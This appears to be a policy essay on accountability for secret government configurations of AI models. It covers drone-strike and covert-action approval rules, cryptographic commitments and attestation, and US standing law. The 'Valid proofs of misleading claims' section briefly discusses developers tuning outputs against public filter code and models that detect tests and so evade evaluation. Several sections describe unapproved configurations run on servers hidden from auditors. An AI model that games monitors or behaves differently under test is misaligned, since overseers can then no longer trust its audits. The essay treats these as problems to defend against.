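In May 2013 the Obama administration adopted rules for killing or capturing terrorism suspects outside war zones. The White House published a summary of "certain key elements" and kept the rest secret. The government released the 18-page text, with some parts blacked out, in August 2016 after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) won a court order, according to WFSU's *U.S. releases procedures for approving strikes against terror suspects* (2016). Outsiders could then compare the summary with the text it was based on. Just Security's *The Presidential Policy Guidance for targeting and capture* found little major information that the government had not already disclosed, and described the release as valuable mainly for revealing the detailed procedure.

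The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) set out these steps for a known individual:

1. An agency nominated the person, and its general counsel confirmed that the person was a lawful target.
2. Deputies from eight bodies, including the State Department, the Justice Department and the CIA, considered the case.
3. The head of the nominating agency could approve the strike only if the heads of the other relevant agencies agreed unanimously and the president knew of the plan. The agency head could not delegate this decision.
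4. If the heads disagreed and the nominating agency still wanted the strike, or if the target was a U.S. person, the president decided.

Each operational plan had to state how long its authority lasted, and officials reviewed the list of approved people every year. Selected members of Congress received notice of new plans, expanded authority and completed operations, and an update on approved targets at least every three months. The released text discloses these rules without naming a target.

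It also left large gaps. The Intercept's *White House finally releases its playbook for killing and capturing terror suspects* (2016) objected that the text gave no new insight into when, where and under what authority the government could kill someone. For targets other than known individuals, each agency followed its own internal process, so a reader cannot tell who approved a strike. The rules did not apply in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and Just Security asked which rules applied there. In extraordinary cases, the president could approve a strike that departed from the guidance. The unanimity rule therefore restrained the agencies but not the president, which a reader could not have known from the standards alone.

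Later administrations disclosed less. Classified White House (2017) guidance replaced the 2013 rules. According to Miyake, a scholar who described the guidance for Japanese readers, the first Trump administration would not acknowledge that it existed, and the ACLU and *The New York Times* sued for its release in December 2017.

In February 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to order strikes. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* contrasts this with the process for Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, when a strike needed unanimous approval from seven decision-makers, including the president. Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) reports that the new rules let senior officers strike without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation.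 The Pentagon gave Air Force Times no official statement. The public learned of the change from anonymous officials, and Hegseth then confirmed CBS's report by posting "Correct" on X.

The 2025 directive also widened the range of people whom commanders could target. But moving approval from the White House to a commander would have mattered even if the definition of a target had stayed the same, because fewer people could then refuse. Moving the power to relax an AI model's rules from an agency head to a program office would matter for the same reason.

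### How the law on covert action works

A covert action is an operation to influence conditions abroad in which the government hides its own role. The law on approving these secret operations is public. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to determine in a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president can decide first, but someone must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. Otherwise, a finding cannot approve something that has already happened. It must name every agency that takes a significant part, and agencies may not spend money on a covert action without a finding.

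The law also contains fixed prohibitions. A finding cannot authorize a breach of the Constitution or a statute, and no covert action may be intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media.

Congress receives notice but has no vote on the finding. The president must normally report it in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit the report to eight congressional leaders, often called the Gang of Eight, but must give them written reasons for the restriction. Within 180 days, the president must either give the full committees access to the finding or justify the restriction again. The president must also notify the committees of significant changes to an approved action.

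Several of these rules would suit AI models. The limit on retroactive approval would stop an agency from using a model under relaxed rules for months and documenting the change afterward. The spending rule gives officials a strong reason to obtain approval, because spending without it is illegal. The 180-day rule shows how a limit on who is told can expire unless someone justifies keeping it.

The law's weak point is its definition of covert action. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains that military activities can look much like covert action but fall outside these rules when they support a larger military operation. Congress has expressed concern that the military overuses the label "operational preparation of the environment" and so avoids the intelligence committees. An agency could similarly call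 a relaxation of its model's rules "tuning" or "a software update". An agency should therefore need approval for any change that makes the model do something the baseline model refuses, whatever the agency calls the change.

### A review body inside the company

The drone guidance and the covert-action law govern officials. The former Google DeepMind researcher's proposal, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, would add a check inside the supplier. The company's chief scientist would appoint a seven-member Review Body, with at least four members from AI research, two from teams that work with the public sector or defense, and one from another field, such as the law of armed conflict.

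Before the company signs a contract that might involve targeting or profiling, the Body would have ten business days, or up to twenty if needed, to judge whether the contract meets the two Standards. It could not block the contract. If it found a breach, only the chief scientist or the chief executive could decide to go ahead, and would have to explain the decision in writing. If six of the seven members still objected, or five in a case about the use of force, the dispute would go to a committee of the company's board, which would not have to act. The Body could veto only the removal or weakening of the monitoring and shutdown tools that the company uses to detect violations.

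The main pressure on leadership comes from a yearly report to AI staff. It would show how many times leaders overrode the Body, whether the chief scientist or chief executive did so, and whether the Body maintained its objection. Employees could also ask whether leadership had overridden a finding about the project they work on. If it had, the company could not require them to stay on the project.

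Leaders could still abolish the Body, but they would have to give AI staff 30 days' notice and disclose every unresolved finding. A budget cut or a vacancy left open for more than 30 days would trigger the same duty. These rules would make it difficult to weaken the Body quietly, the way the researcher says Google's 2018 AI principles were weakened.

The proposal depends heavily on the chief scientist, who appoints the members, can remove them with a written explanation, and can override them. The members' findings would also be legally privileged, so the company could keep them from a court. However, the override count contains no operational detail, so a company could publish it for citizens as easily as for staff.

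### What a summary should state about authority

A summary should name roles instead of people, because a role stays the same when its holder leaves, and naming individuals would expose them to harassment without helping citizens much. It should also state how many people must approve an exception and whom they answer to. If each approver refuses 40 percent of improper requests, a single approver lets 60 percent through, while requiring approval from three who decide independently lets through about 22 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). But if all three work for the same minister and the minister wants the approval, they may well decide alike, and the share let through rises back toward 60 percent.

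An entry also needs an expiry date, a list of who receives the full text, and the number of relaxations. For the invented Larkfield Analyst, it might read:

> The Office's chief lawyer and Larkfield's head of safety must both approve any new relaxation, and neither may delegate the decision. Approval lapses after 12 months unless both sign again. The inspector general and the intelligence committee's senior members from government and opposition receive the full text within 14 days. In 2026 the two approvers received four requests for new relaxations and granted one. They also renewed two existing ones. Three relaxations were in force on 31 December, and between 100 and 500 analysts could use them.

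With this entry, the woman whose brother lives abroad could ask the chief lawyer's superiors why the Office renewed category 2, and she would know that an opposition legislator had seen the full text.

### What yearly counts reveal and conceal

US intelligence agencies already publish counts of this kind. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let them target foreigners abroad with help from American communications companies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates 349,823 targets in 2025, about 20 percent more than in 2024. ExecutiveGov reports that the surveillance court issued three Section 702 orders that year.

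Both figures describe the same program, which has about 117,000 targets for every order. The court approves broad certifications, such as one from April 2025 on international drug trafficking, and the agencies then choose targets under them. The number of targets could double without a fourth order, so a reader who saw only the number of orders would have almost no idea of the program's size.

The totals also depend on how ODNI counts orders. It counts the renewal of an order but not an amendment to it. Watching one American abroad for a full year therefore adds at least five to the total, because each order lasts no more than 90 days, while adding a newly discovered account to an order adds nothing. A single event can also distort a figure. The number of Americans whose identities the NSA revealed at another agency's request rose from 12,873 to 24,487 in 2025, and ODNI attributes the rise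 to one report about foreign hackers. Without that explanation, a reader would probably have suspected a change of policy.

A yearly count of renewals does not show how much a single renewal can matter. Section 702 has lapsed, but *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court renewed its approval on 17 March 2026, which lets collection continue until March 2027. The privacy group EPIC calls that order the only legal document keeping the program alive. The government has not released the court's opinion, and *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law* (Starks, 2026) describes the complaint that withholding it is illegal.

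Counts of relaxations for AI models would have the same problem. The figures below are invented.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in the year | 1 | 12 |
| Analysts covered by each | 2,000 | 5 |
| Length of each | 365 days | 14 days |
| Analyst-days of relaxed use | 730,000 | 840 |

Counting only approvals makes Office B look twelve times as permissive as Office A, but Office A allows about 870 times as much relaxed use when measured in analyst-days. The DeepMind researcher's framework reduces this problem by counting each agency and end user separately, even when they share one contract. An agency could add the number of analysts in broad bands, as the Larkfield entry does. It should also report how many relaxations are in force, since one that lasts five years would otherwise appear only in the first year's total.

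A count of zero relaxations, like a count of zero reviews of autonomous weapons, is ambiguous. The standing rules may be so loose that nobody needs a relaxation, and readers can judge that only if they also have the list of categories and prohibitions.

### Objections to naming the approvers

Naming an office tells adversaries whom to bribe, hack or threaten. This risk is serious when the approver works in a small unit, so a summary can describe that person by rank and function, for example "a senior lawyer outside the program". The risk is less serious for agency heads and chief lawyers, whose posts are already public. Human Rights First quotes Matt Olsen, a former director of the National Counterterrorism Center, who welcomed the release of the drone procedures and said such transparency "contributes to our overall national security".

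Pressure can also come from above, and secrecy doesn't protect against it because superiors already know who the officials are. In February 2025 the Trump administration fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. CBS News reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he wanted the best lawyers and that the removals ensured there were no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief". If a published rule requires a lawyer's approval, outsiders at least have a reason to ask what happens to that requirement after the government removes the lawyer.

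The named official may also not be the real decision-maker. A chief lawyer who signs forty approvals a year, each drafted by the program office with the supplier's engineers, may approve whatever arrives. It would help to publish who proposes each relaxation as well as who approves it, and how many proposals are refused. The drone guidance addressed part of this problem by forbidding agency heads to delegate. No summary can rule out pressure from a president's adviser, but a named official who must sign has a reason to resist it, because they will have to answer for the decision.

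The last objection is that a company has no democratic authority to approve what a state does. As AFPI's Thayer argued in the Anthropic case, a supplier should not hold a private veto over lawful operations. That is a good reason never to let a company's signature replace an official's. But a company also lacks that authority when it relaxes its model's rules for an agency on its own judgment, and doing so adds to the state's power instead of limiting it. In the Larkfield example, the head of safety decides only what Larkfield's product will do, and the chief lawyer decides whether the Office may use it that way. If Larkfield refuses, the Office can buy another model or ask parliament to change the law, and either way a public official has to take responsibility for the decision.

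## Proving that a public summary matches a classified configuration

A chief lawyer who signs off on relaxing a rule can be held accountable for that decision only if the published rule is the one the model runs under. The public summary could misdescribe the full text, the agency's servers could run something other than that text, or the model could fail to follow the text. Checking for each failure requires different tools and still requires a person with security clearance.

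| Link | What could go wrong | Technical tool | What a person must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary to full text | The summary omits or softens a clause | Commitment, Merkle tree, zero-knowledge proof | Read the full text and judge whether the summary is fair |
| Full text to deployed system | The servers run a different prompt, filter or model | Attestation | Find every server |
| Deployed system to behavior | The model does what the text forbids | Tests, logs, re-running of past requests | Choose the tests and judge the answers |

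### Fixing a secret text in public

A commitment fixes a secret text without revealing it. It relies on a hash function, a public calculation that turns a document of any length into a short code. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the document gives a completely different code. The agency publishes

C = H(text, r)

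where H is the hash function and r is a long random number that the agency stores with the text. To open the commitment later, the agency hands over the text and r, and anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with C.

A commitment has to be binding and hiding. Binding means the agency cannot find a second text that gives the same C, so it cannot produce a milder version when a court asks for the original. Hiding means nobody can work out the text from C. With SHA-256, both properties hold only while nobody has enough computing power to break the function. Other methods, such as the Pedersen commitment, hide the text even from an adversary with unlimited computing power, although they are binding only if the agency's own computing power is limited. These methods may appeal to an intelligence agency worried about what a rival could decode in thirty years.

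The random number r matters most when a clause is easy to guess. Suppose a clause requires flagging visa applicants after more than a certain number of visits to a region, and a smuggler has guessed the wording but not the number. Without r, the smuggler could hash the sentence with one visit, two visits and so on until a code matched C. A laptop could test a thousand guesses in well under a second. If r is a 256-bit number, the smuggler would also have to guess r, which has about 10^77 possible values.

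The agency also has to publish C somewhere it cannot secretly change it. On its own website, it could replace the code whenever it replaced the text, or show inspectors one code and the public another. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, call the second problem a split view and use special hardware to prevent it. For one short code every three months, an official gazette with copies in many libraries would probably be enough.

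### Opening one clause out of eight

With a single commitment, the agency would have to reveal the whole text to prove what one clause says. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets it open one clause at a time. Suppose the secret spec for the invented Larkfield Analyst has eight clauses. Clauses 1 to 3 describe the relaxed categories in full, clause 4 sets out who approves them, and clauses 5 to 8 are the prohibitions. The Office would build the tree as follows:

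1. It commits to each clause with a separate random number, so h1 = H(clause 1, r1), and so on up to h8.
2. It hashes neighboring codes in pairs, which gives h12 = H(h1, h2), then h34, h56 and h78.
3. It hashes those in pairs, which gives h1234 = H(h12, h34) and h5678 = H(h56, h78).
4. It hashes the last two codes together, which gives the root, H(h1234, h5678).

The Office publishes only the root, alongside its summary of 1 September 2026. Five years later, a court orders it to show clause 2, on analyzing the messages of people abroad, to the woman whose brother lives there. Her lawyer receives the clause, r2 and the codes h1, h34 and h5678. The lawyer calculates h2 from the clause and r2, then combines it with h1 to get h12, with h34 to get h1234, and with h5678 to get the root. If the result matches the root in the 2026 gazette, the clause is the one the Office committed to. The other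 seven clauses remain secret. The lawyer would need only ten codes, instead of three, for a text with 1,000 clauses.

Each clause needs its own random number. The lawyer now holds h1, the code for clause 1, and could test guesses at the clause against it if the Office had used no random numbers. The lawyer could do the same if the Office had used one random number for every clause, because the lawyer would already have that number.

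The Office can open the prohibitions on the first day by publishing clauses 5 to 8 with their random numbers, plus h1234. Any reader could then calculate the root and confirm that the four prohibitions appear word for word in the secret text, but could not tell whether clause 3 contains an exception to clause 6.

### Proposals built for secret courts

Cryptographers worked on this problem for surveillance before anyone raised it for AI. Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, considered the extreme case where both an agency's records and the rules it must follow are secret. They used zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The agency commits to its records and then proves that they comply with the rules. Nobody can back-date a record, and the system could run on the public Ethereum blockchain.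 In one variant, an agency that broke a rule would have to pay a fee, but the record of what it did would stay secret.

Proof that an agency obeyed a secret rule reassures only people who already trust the rule. A public summary would help somewhat, because readers would at least know what kind of rule the agency had followed.

A year later, *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presented a system for the US courts that order technology companies to hand over customers' data. Judges often seal these orders and then forget to unseal them. Judge Stephen Smith had proposed a public cover sheet for each sealed order, listing facts such as the type of data and the suspected crime. This is close to a public summary, and Frankle and colleagues wanted to show how much more cryptography could add.

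In one proposed system for surveillance orders, a judge who signs an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger that nobody can edit, along with the date the seal expires. The agency then posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. The courts also calculate national totals by secure multiparty computation, in which each court contributes its figures without showing them to the others. In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under this system, no court's commitment would have matched a forged order, so an honest company would have had reason to refuse it.

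The measured computing requirements were modest even in 2018. Each proof was 287 bytes, about the size of two text messages, and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create. Checking that two commitments contain the same text took a few milliseconds, and checking that a request matches one of 1,000 orders, without revealing which, took about a third of a second. The files needed to create the proofs totaled about a gigabyte. Totaling figures from 1,000 simulated courts took less than 20 seconds, though counting how many courts exceeded a threshold was far slower. Someone also has to generate the system's keys from random numbers, and anyone who knew those numbers could forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions generate the keys together, so that a forgery would need all of them to cooperate.

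The design transfers fairly well to AI. The hypothetical surveillance rule discussed earlier requires a judge's order number for each search about a protected person. Every month, an agency could prove without naming anyone that each entry in its secret log matches an order on the court's ledger.

But no technology can force people to record what they did. Frankle and colleagues expect the agency and the company to report each other's omissions, but concede that this fails if the two collude. Their last resort is the judge at trial, who can ask whether the evidence has the right entries. An AI developer and the agency that pays it have more reason to collude than a police force and a company that would rather not hand over its customers' data. Intelligence work also seldom leads to a trial.

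### What a zero-knowledge proof could show about a spec

A zero-knowledge proof works best for statements that a simple program can check. For a secret spec, the Office could prove that:

- the text has exactly three clauses under the heading "relaxed behavior", as the summary claims
- version 4 has the same approval rule as version 3, although other clauses changed
- the text that the inspector general signed is the text behind the published root

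These proofs don't depend on what the words mean. If the Office put a fourth relaxation under "formatting guidance", the proof that "relaxed behavior" contains three clauses would still be valid. A proof about the text also couldn't show that the Office had loaded that text onto its servers.

### How attestation works

Even for public products, a published text may not match the running system. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and the company blamed part of Grok's system prompt. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the text xAI blamed did not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell access to their models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering a request was the one described in the developer's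 safety documents. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for a series of different models over nineteen months.

The obstacle does not seem to be technical. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate labels each version of a model with a hash of its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the model has not changed.

Attestation goes further, because the hardware itself signs a statement of what it is running. It needs a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot look into or alter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used one to prove that a safety filter had run on each answer from an AI agent. The process has four steps:

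1. The operator loads a program into the sealed area, and the hardware calculates a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. The program handles a request, then hashes the request and the answer together.
3. The hardware puts both hashes into a report and signs it with a key that the operator cannot reach.
4. Whoever checks the report confirms the signature with the hardware supplier's certificate, compares the measurement with the hash of the program they expected, and compares the other hash with the request and answer they have.

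*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one such technology, explains that without these steps an operator could alter the code before loading it or run a different program that imitates the right one.

For a government configuration, the measurement would have to cover the system prompt, the filters and the model's parameters. Chan suggests using attestation to check that a developer's working system prompt matches the published one. The same check works for a secret prompt if the developer has committed to it. *KNOX* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's permissions, binding them to the instructions they came from so nobody can swap in a looser set later.

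Attestation is much less useful for verifying how a model was trained. A hash of the parameters identifies the model but not the document the developer trained it on. A developer could run the training in sealed hardware, but *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) notes that this would not let users of a closed model verify how the company trained it. An auditor with access to the training code and data could use it to do so.

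### What attestation costs

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses sealed hardware to test a model whose developer and auditor do not trust each other. The developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted test, so neither sees the other's secrets. The hardware signs a record that ties the score to hashes of the model and the test, and the record goes into a public log. A person who later uses the model can get a signed statement that the answer came from the model with that score.

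The prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud at 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without the protection. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expected graphics chips with built-in sealing to reduce the overhead to about five times.

Later systems add much less time. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, answers took 34 percent longer on average, and the checks caught all 210 simulated attacks, which included altered filter code and forged reports. *OpenPcc* (2026), which attests both the main processor and the graphics chip, adds a single-digit percentage to the time the graphics chip needs. Shiina and colleagues require a system to record the content, recipient and reason in a tamper-evident log before any of a user's data leaves the sealed area. This logging added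 about 0.5 percent to the time an agent needed for its tasks. Only the 34 percent figure includes the slowdown from the sealed hardware.

The surveillance rule works only if the agency cannot edit its log, and the logging method could fix this weakness. The servers could withhold any answer about a protected person until the log had recorded the search and the order number.

### Classified networks and the cleared auditor

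Attestation protects a customer from whoever runs the servers. Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services built on sealed hardware, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. These services protect their users. On a classified network, the agency that uses the model usually also controls access to the servers. The people who need protection are outside the network and cannot connect to the servers to request an attestation report.

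The agency could publish a signed report, since the report contains only hashes. But it would show only that one machine ran the approved configuration at one moment. The Office could keep an approved copy of Larkfield Analyst on one server for inspections and let analysts use a looser version on another.

The supplier that vouches for the hardware may depend on the agency. Amazon's technology signed the reports in the experiments by Schnabl and by Jin, and Amazon also sells cloud services to US intelligence agencies. A government that wanted a false report could put pressure on such a supplier. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several suppliers' hardware, so each party can choose which signature to trust. They warn that this also gives secrets more places to leak from, which would worry an intelligence agency.

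Arms control inspectors have used physical evidence to check what a military keeps secret. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no comparable measurement, and that research into the inner workings of models does not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

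*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building verification devices into military systems and acknowledges that a state could stop the verification at any moment. Two rival states might continue anyway, because each could stop if the other did. Citizens have no such threat against their own intelligence agency, so a law would have to provide one. It could forbid an agency to pay for a model once the agency's auditor loses access, just as American agencies may not spend money on a covert action without a presidential finding.

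The technical tools also need more work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification for treaties on AI, each providing separate evidence. According to the paper, some hardware problems remain unsolved, such as checking that a finished chip matches its design, but the layers that rely on personnel should give some assurance with relatively little preparation. An agency could therefore start with a cleared auditor and add attestation later.

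For Larkfield Analyst, the auditor would need to:

1. Calculate the root from the full text, compare it with the gazette, and read the summary against the text clause by clause.
2. List every server that runs the model, using purchase and licensing records, and demand a new attestation report from each. The report should include a random number that the auditor has just chosen, so that the Office cannot reuse an old one.
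3. Re-run a random sample of logged requests on a reference copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to do this even though the same model can give slightly different results each time. It needs the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model, but the auditor could.
4. Ask the model test questions through an ordinary analyst's account, without warning the Office.

The sample can be small. If 1 percent of logged answers came from an unapproved configuration, 300 randomly chosen answers would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^300). The log has to be complete, however, because an unapproved server might not write to it.

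The public would see only a signed statement from the auditor, published with each summary, that lists the checks the Office passed and those the auditor could not carry out. A sentence such as "the Office refused access to two servers" would reveal very little to a foreign intelligence service but would give legislators a reason to call a hearing. The auditor could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the full secret report. If a scandal followed, an inquiry could open the commitment and find out what the auditor had known.

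Between visits, an automated system could send the auditor basic figures. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system for business customers, in which software reviews their requests for signs of misuse and OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. On a classified network, the auditor could receive a weekly count of alerts by type without any of the content. The agency would still control the connection, so a week without a report should count as a failed check.

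### Valid proofs of misleading claims

The link from the deployed system to its behavior is the weakest. Even if the summary, the text and the servers all match, the model may not do what the text says, so developers also need to report how well their models follow their specs. An experiment by Jin and colleagues shows how large this gap can be. Their hardware proved that a filter had checked each answer, but the filter caught only 54 percent of the unsafe examples in their test, and the proof would have been equally valid for the 46 percent it missed. Since the filter's code has to be public for the check to work, a dishonest developer could also test against it until harmful answers got through. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the system as proof of safety.

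An attested audit has a similar limit. It proves that a particular model got a particular score, but the score is only as informative as the test. Chan notes that as models get better at recognizing their situation, it may become harder to elicit the behavior a test is meant to detect.

A summary can also mislead readers when the commitment is valid. Suppose Larkfield Analyst's summary states that the model may not recommend arresting a particular person, and the secret clause adds that ranking people by how urgently the police should question them does not count as a recommendation. The Office can publish an accurate root for that text. The clause will open correctly in court, every server can attest that it runs the approved version, and the model may follow the clause perfectly. A resident who reads the summary will still believe that the model plays no part in deciding whom the police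 pick up.

An open-weight model in sealed hardware could look for such gaps by comparing the secret text with the summary, then publish a signed verdict on whether the summary is fair. But the Office's lawyers could try different wordings on their own copy of the model until one passed, so the auditor would still have to read the clause. If the auditor missed the problem too, the commitment would at least stop the Office from rewriting the clause before a court opened it.

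## Why people affected by secret configurations struggle to sue

A court can open a committed clause only when somebody brings a case, and in the United States most people who suspect that a secret configuration affected them would lose at the start because they lack standing. To have standing in federal court under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff must show that they have a concrete injury of their own that is actual or imminent, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling in their favor would likely repair it.

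Suppose border officers search the laptop of the woman in the Larkfield example whenever she comes home from visiting her brother. The search is plainly an injury, but the evidence that Larkfield Analyst prompted it, perhaps a log entry linking her to one of her brother's contacts, is on a classified network. If nobody has searched her and she only fears that the Office has mapped her contacts, she can't prove an injury either. Anthropic avoided this problem in its suits because the Pentagon had publicly designated the company.

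### Four surveillance cases

After the Army helped put down riots in Detroit in 1967, its intelligence branch began collecting information on civilian political activity. Activists sued, arguing that the system discouraged them from speaking freely. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected their claim by five votes to four, finding no "objective harm or threat of specific future harm." As the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Laird v. Tatum* explains, the majority thought the plaintiffs could point only to the program's existence, not to anything the Army had done to them. Justice Douglas wrote in dissent that the Army had targeted these plaintiffs. Under the majority's reasoning, a person whose messages a model has analyzed may have no case until an official acts on the result.

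The plaintiffs in *ACLU v. NSA*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in 2007, were journalists, academics and lawyers who regularly spoke with people overseas. The government had admitted that the NSA was intercepting international calls and emails without warrants when it suspected one party of links to al-Qaeda. The trial court found these admissions sufficient and ruled for the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs lost the appeal two to one because none could show that the NSA had intercepted their own messages. Some had stopped discussing sensitive matters by phone or email, and The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes Judge Batchelder's view that this had "negated any possibility" of interception. People who can't prove they were intercepted therefore don't improve their case by showing that they stopped communicating.

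This case is probably the best guide to how a public summary would fare in court, because the government's admissions were close to being one. They described a category, the people it covered and the president's approval. The data-mining claim, which was the most like an AI case, got even less far. The trial court dismissed it because nobody could argue it without secret evidence.

Amnesty International USA and others challenged Section 702, the law on targeting foreigners abroad, on the day it took effect in 2008. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), five U.S. Supreme Court justices required an injury that was "certainly impending". For that injury to occur, they reasoned, the government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use Section 702 instead of another power, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in intercepting something, and catch the plaintiffs' own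 messages. This requirement is hard to meet even when each step is likely, because five steps with independent 90 percent chances would all happen only 59 percent of the time. In his dissent, Justice Breyer (2013) thought interception was as likely as most future events that common sense predicts.

The justices also considered whether the government could tell the judge privately if it was monitoring the plaintiffs. The majority rejected this idea because a terrorist could then sue to find out whether he was under surveillance. It also gave no weight to the money some plaintiffs had spent flying abroad to talk in person, since people can't create standing by paying to avoid a harm they only fear.

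The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, came closest to winning with its challenge to Upstream, a program in which the NSA copies messages from the cables that carry internet traffic. Wikimedia argued that its users generated so much traffic that some of it had to cross every international link, so if the NSA copied everything on even one link, it had copied Wikimedia's communications. According to the Georgetown Free Speech Project, the trial judge dismissed the suit in 2015, an appeals court revived it in 2017, and the same judge ruled against Wikimedia again in 2019.

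In *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency* (2021), the Fourth Circuit held that the lower court had been wrong about standing. Midpage's *Wikimedia Foundation v. NSA/CSS* attributes this largely to a 2011 surveillance court opinion that the government had declassified. Official publication had therefore given Wikimedia evidence that earlier plaintiffs lacked. The Fourth Circuit ended the suit anyway because continuing it might have exposed state secrets, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. After almost eight years of litigation, no judge had ruled on whether Upstream was lawful.

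### Secrets that end a case

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. It goes back to a lawsuit over a B-29 bomber that crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without reading it. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment.

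In *Reynolds*, the state secrets privilege removed only one document from the case, and the widows could continue without it. Lower courts now sometimes dismiss whole suits because of the privilege. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* argues that there is broad confusion about when they may do so. The privilege can also defeat commercial claims. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that it ended a patent and copyright suit over object-based identification software.

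In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a Guantánamo prisoner wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors about his detention in Poland. Journalists had written about the detention site there for years, and the European Court of Human Rights had found that it existed. The Supreme Court still let the government block the testimony, reasoning that official confirmation would do harm that press reports had not. Similarly, a leaked AI configuration might not help a plaintiff much. A published summary is official confirmation, so the government could no longer claim that the categories in it were secret.

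Under FISA, Congress let judges privately examine classified material to decide whether surveillance was lawful. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), three Muslim men from California said that the FBI had used an informant to spy on their mosques because of their religion. An appeals court held that FISA's procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, partly because the statute never mentions the privilege, but it did not decide when secrecy can end a case.

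If the woman sued, the Office's best defense might be that the model had never processed anything about her. Presenting evidence of this could reveal whether the Office was reading her brother's messages. The Office could therefore argue that it had a good defense but could not safely prove it, and a court that followed the *Wikimedia* ruling might dismiss the case.

### What a public summary would add

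The table sets out what the woman would have to prove and how far the Larkfield summary would help.

| What she must prove | What the summary gives her | What is still secret |
|---|---|---|
| The practice exists | Category 2, which covers analyzing the messages of people abroad | Whether analysts have used it, unless the Office publishes counts |
| The Office analyzed her brother's messages | Nothing | The list of targets |
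| The model inferred something about her | Proof that it is possible | The model's output |
| The inference led to the search | Nothing | The log, and the border officers' reasons |
| A ruling would help her | The names of the offices that can withdraw the category | Whether analysts would make the same inference without the model |

She could still use the summary to challenge category 2 itself rather than a particular search. A court would have a definite rule to review, with a date and an official who approved it. But she would need to show an injury from the rule, which is hard because the Office chooses whose messages to analyze.

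In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an organization can't establish standing by showing that some of its members have probably been harmed. It must name a harmed member, unless the conduct affects every member. If a union has 1,000 members, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance that the Office has analyzed their messages, the chance that it has analyzed at least one member's messages is more than 99 percent. The union would still lack standing because it couldn't name an affected member. By contrast, the ACLU had standing to challenge the NSA's bulk collection of call records in 2015, because the leaked order covered every customer of its telephone company.

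A summary should therefore state whether a model screens everyone in a group or only people officials select. Any applicant would have a much better claim if the summary said "screens every visa application" rather than "assists with visa applications". A smuggler would learn little from the more specific wording, since applicants already expect scrutiny.

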